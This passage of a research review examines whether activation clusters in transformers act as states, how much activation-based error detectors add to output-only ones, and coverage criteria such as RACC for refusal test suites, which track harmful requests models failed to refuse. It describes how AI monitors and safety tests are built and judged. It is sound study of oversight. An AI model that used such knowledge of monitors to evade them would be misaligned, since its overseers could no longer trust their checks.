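A recovered transition table can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the clusters. To test whether the clusters affect the network's predictions, X replaced the activation at one position with an activation from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. If a cluster works as a single state, swaps within it should hardly change the output. The results table gives the divergence between the network's predictions before and after each swap.

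| Regime | Same cluster | Different cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 | 0.2269 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 | 0.0722 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |

The difference shrinks by a factor of about 100 from the easy regime to the hard one, but the regimes are not directly comparable because all four states produce similar symbols in the hard regime, so no swap could change the predictions much. Swaps between clusters still had three times the effect of swaps within them in the hard regime, compared with 27 times in the easy regime and 11 times in the medium one.

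A second intervention replaces the activation with the centre of a chosen cluster. If the cluster represents state 2, say, the network should predict symbols with state 2's probabilities. This tests the meaning of a cluster more directly than a swap does, because the correct output is known exactly. The figures below give the divergence of the network's predictions from the correct output.

| Regime | No change | Centre of the correct cluster | Centre of a wrong cluster |
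|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium regimes, only the correct cluster centre brings the output closer to its target. In the hard regime, a wrong centre helps almost as much, so the choice of cluster makes no detectable difference. The correct centre never reproduces the target exactly, probably because the network is usually uncertain about the state. In the easy regime, even an ideal predictor given only the earlier symbols can identify the current state just 56% of the time, and the clusters match the state 49% of the time. A cluster is therefore closer to a typical belief about the state than to the state.

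A cluster centre is an average, so it may lie where no real activation does. Swaps avoid this problem because they use activations that the network has produced. Both interventions, however, may come too late in the network to reveal much about how it works. X calls the point he changed "resid_post_1". If the numbering starts from zero, as is usual, this is the output of the second and last layer, which alone determines the prediction at that position. A swap there gives one sequence the other's prediction. It shows whether contexts in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not whether the network uses the clusters in its earlier calculations. Changing an earlier layer and measuring the effect on later positions would be a stronger test.

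### Does the latest state contain enough history?

Any sequence of labels yields a transition table, even if the next label doesn't depend on earlier labels or depends on a long history of them. The Markov-order test checks for such cases by predicting each cluster label in three ways: from overall frequencies, from the previous label, and from the previous two labels. Each method's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the method gave to the actual label, so lower is better.

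In the easy regime, knowing the previous label reduced the score from 1.371 to 1.266, a gain of 0.104. Knowing the label before that reduced it by another 0.011. In the medium regime, the corresponding gains were 0.032 and 0.005. In the hard regime, the previous label gave practically no gain. One step of history is therefore a reasonable but inexact approximation in the easy regime.

For comparison, the same calculation on the true states gives a gain of about 0.32 from knowing the previous state. The clusters retain about a third of that gain in the easy regime and a tenth in the medium one. A transition table can therefore look fairly accurate even when the sequence of clusters predicts what comes next much less well than the sequence of true states does.

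X repeated the recovery and order tests with a second transition table and again found that the results got worse as the symbols revealed less. He does not report an untrained control for this table, so the main evidence that training matters, the medium result, comes from a single process. That result also rests on five runs. The trained network did better in all five, but five fair coin tosses also all land the same way one time in 16. The smaller p-value of 0.0086 depends on the differences being normally distributed.

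The method also used information that would be unavailable for a real language model. X gave k-means the number of states to look for and used the true labels to match clusters to states. He says the results do not support any claim about state machines in large language models.

### What activations add to the visible output

Reading a model's activations requires more access than reading its answers, so an error detector that uses activations should be judged by how much they add to a detector that already makes good use of the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this in October 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

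In one task, the models had to recall the official identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The output-only detector combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Li and colleagues then added a score from a classifier trained on the activations.

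| Task | Model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9780 | 0.9931 | 0.0043 |
| Recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The activations always helped, but by only about 0.004 on recall and at most 0.039 on multiple choice. The recall gain was small partly because the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room to improve. The gain of 0.0043 still closed more than a third of the gap to a perfect score.

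The gain also depends on how good the output-only detector is. When Li and colleagues left Llama's full response out of the multiple-choice detector, the activations appeared to add 0.060 instead of 0.039. An activation-based monitor can look more useful than it is if its developers compare it with a weak output-only detector.

Li and colleagues did not turn the activations into symbols, so their results do not directly measure the value of a symbolic monitor. Clustering discards information, which suggests that clusters would add less than the activations themselves. But Li and colleagues used one vector per answer, either from a single position or averaged over several, and a sequence of abstract states could contain information about order that this vector lacks.

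Researchers could test what symbolic states contribute by adding them to a strong output-only detector, and separately adding the raw activations to the same detector, using the same questions and the same training and test split. Adding the symbolic states would have to improve detection to justify access to the model's internals. If they did no better than the raw activations, their advantage would have to be something else, such as needing fewer labels or being easier to interpret. Repeating the test with the states in random order would show whether the transitions contribute anything. Zhu and colleagues compared PoLLMgraph with output-based methods only one at a time, and a detector that combined those methods might have been stronger.

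The symbols can also come from the output itself. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from the visible actions of AI agents and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. The construction takes milliseconds and has no settings to tune. For agents, such a machine is a natural alternative to one built from activations.

### Building tests from transformer activations

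*PoLLMgraph* and *LUNA* evaluate a model's outputs but do not select test inputs. Other work uses activations to select or assess tests. *AcTracer* (2024) clusters a test set by the model's internal activations and samples from each cluster, so a tester can estimate performance without checking every answer. *LeCov* (2024) defines coverage criteria based on attention, neurons and uncertainty, and uses them to rank tests and guide the generation of new ones.

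Coverage has so far been a weak guide for testing language models. Ren and colleagues found that neuron-based guidance produced only slightly more adversarial samples (4.56% more in their abstract, 3.35% in their introduction). The coverage criteria were better at measuring variety, tracking the diversity of test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest 2026 counterpart to the coverage tools for recurrent networks. It assesses sets of prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. It records activations from the model's middle layers for 100 harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. It then divides the range along each direction into ten parts and groups the prompts into 32 clusters. Some of its six criteria count the directions or parts that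 a test suite reaches, and others count clusters or combinations of directions.

Wei and colleagues checked how coverage changed when they added different kinds of prompts to a test suite. The table gives average increases for three language models on one collection of harmful requests.

| Added prompts | Six new criteria | Five neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.7% |
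| Reworded copies of existing requests | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Harmful requests that the model failed to refuse | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Neuron coverage rose most for the harmless requests, which are useless for this purpose. Coverage under the new criteria barely rose for them, as expected, since the directions were derived from harmful prompts. The new criteria separated successful attacks from other harmful requests much less clearly, at 7.7% against 5.8%. The partition is also fine-grained for so little data, since dividing 100 prompts into 32 clusters leaves about three prompts in each.

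These criteria treat each prompt as a single point, so they have no counterpart to DeepStellar's transitions or testRNN's words. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) does produce sequences of states, by clustering the steps of a model's written reasoning by the activations behind them, but it uses them to analyse the reasoning, not to generate tests. A coverage criterion could count the transitions in these sequences. It would need the same controls as X's recovered states, plus evidence that tests covering new transitions expose more faults than the same number of randomly chosen tests.
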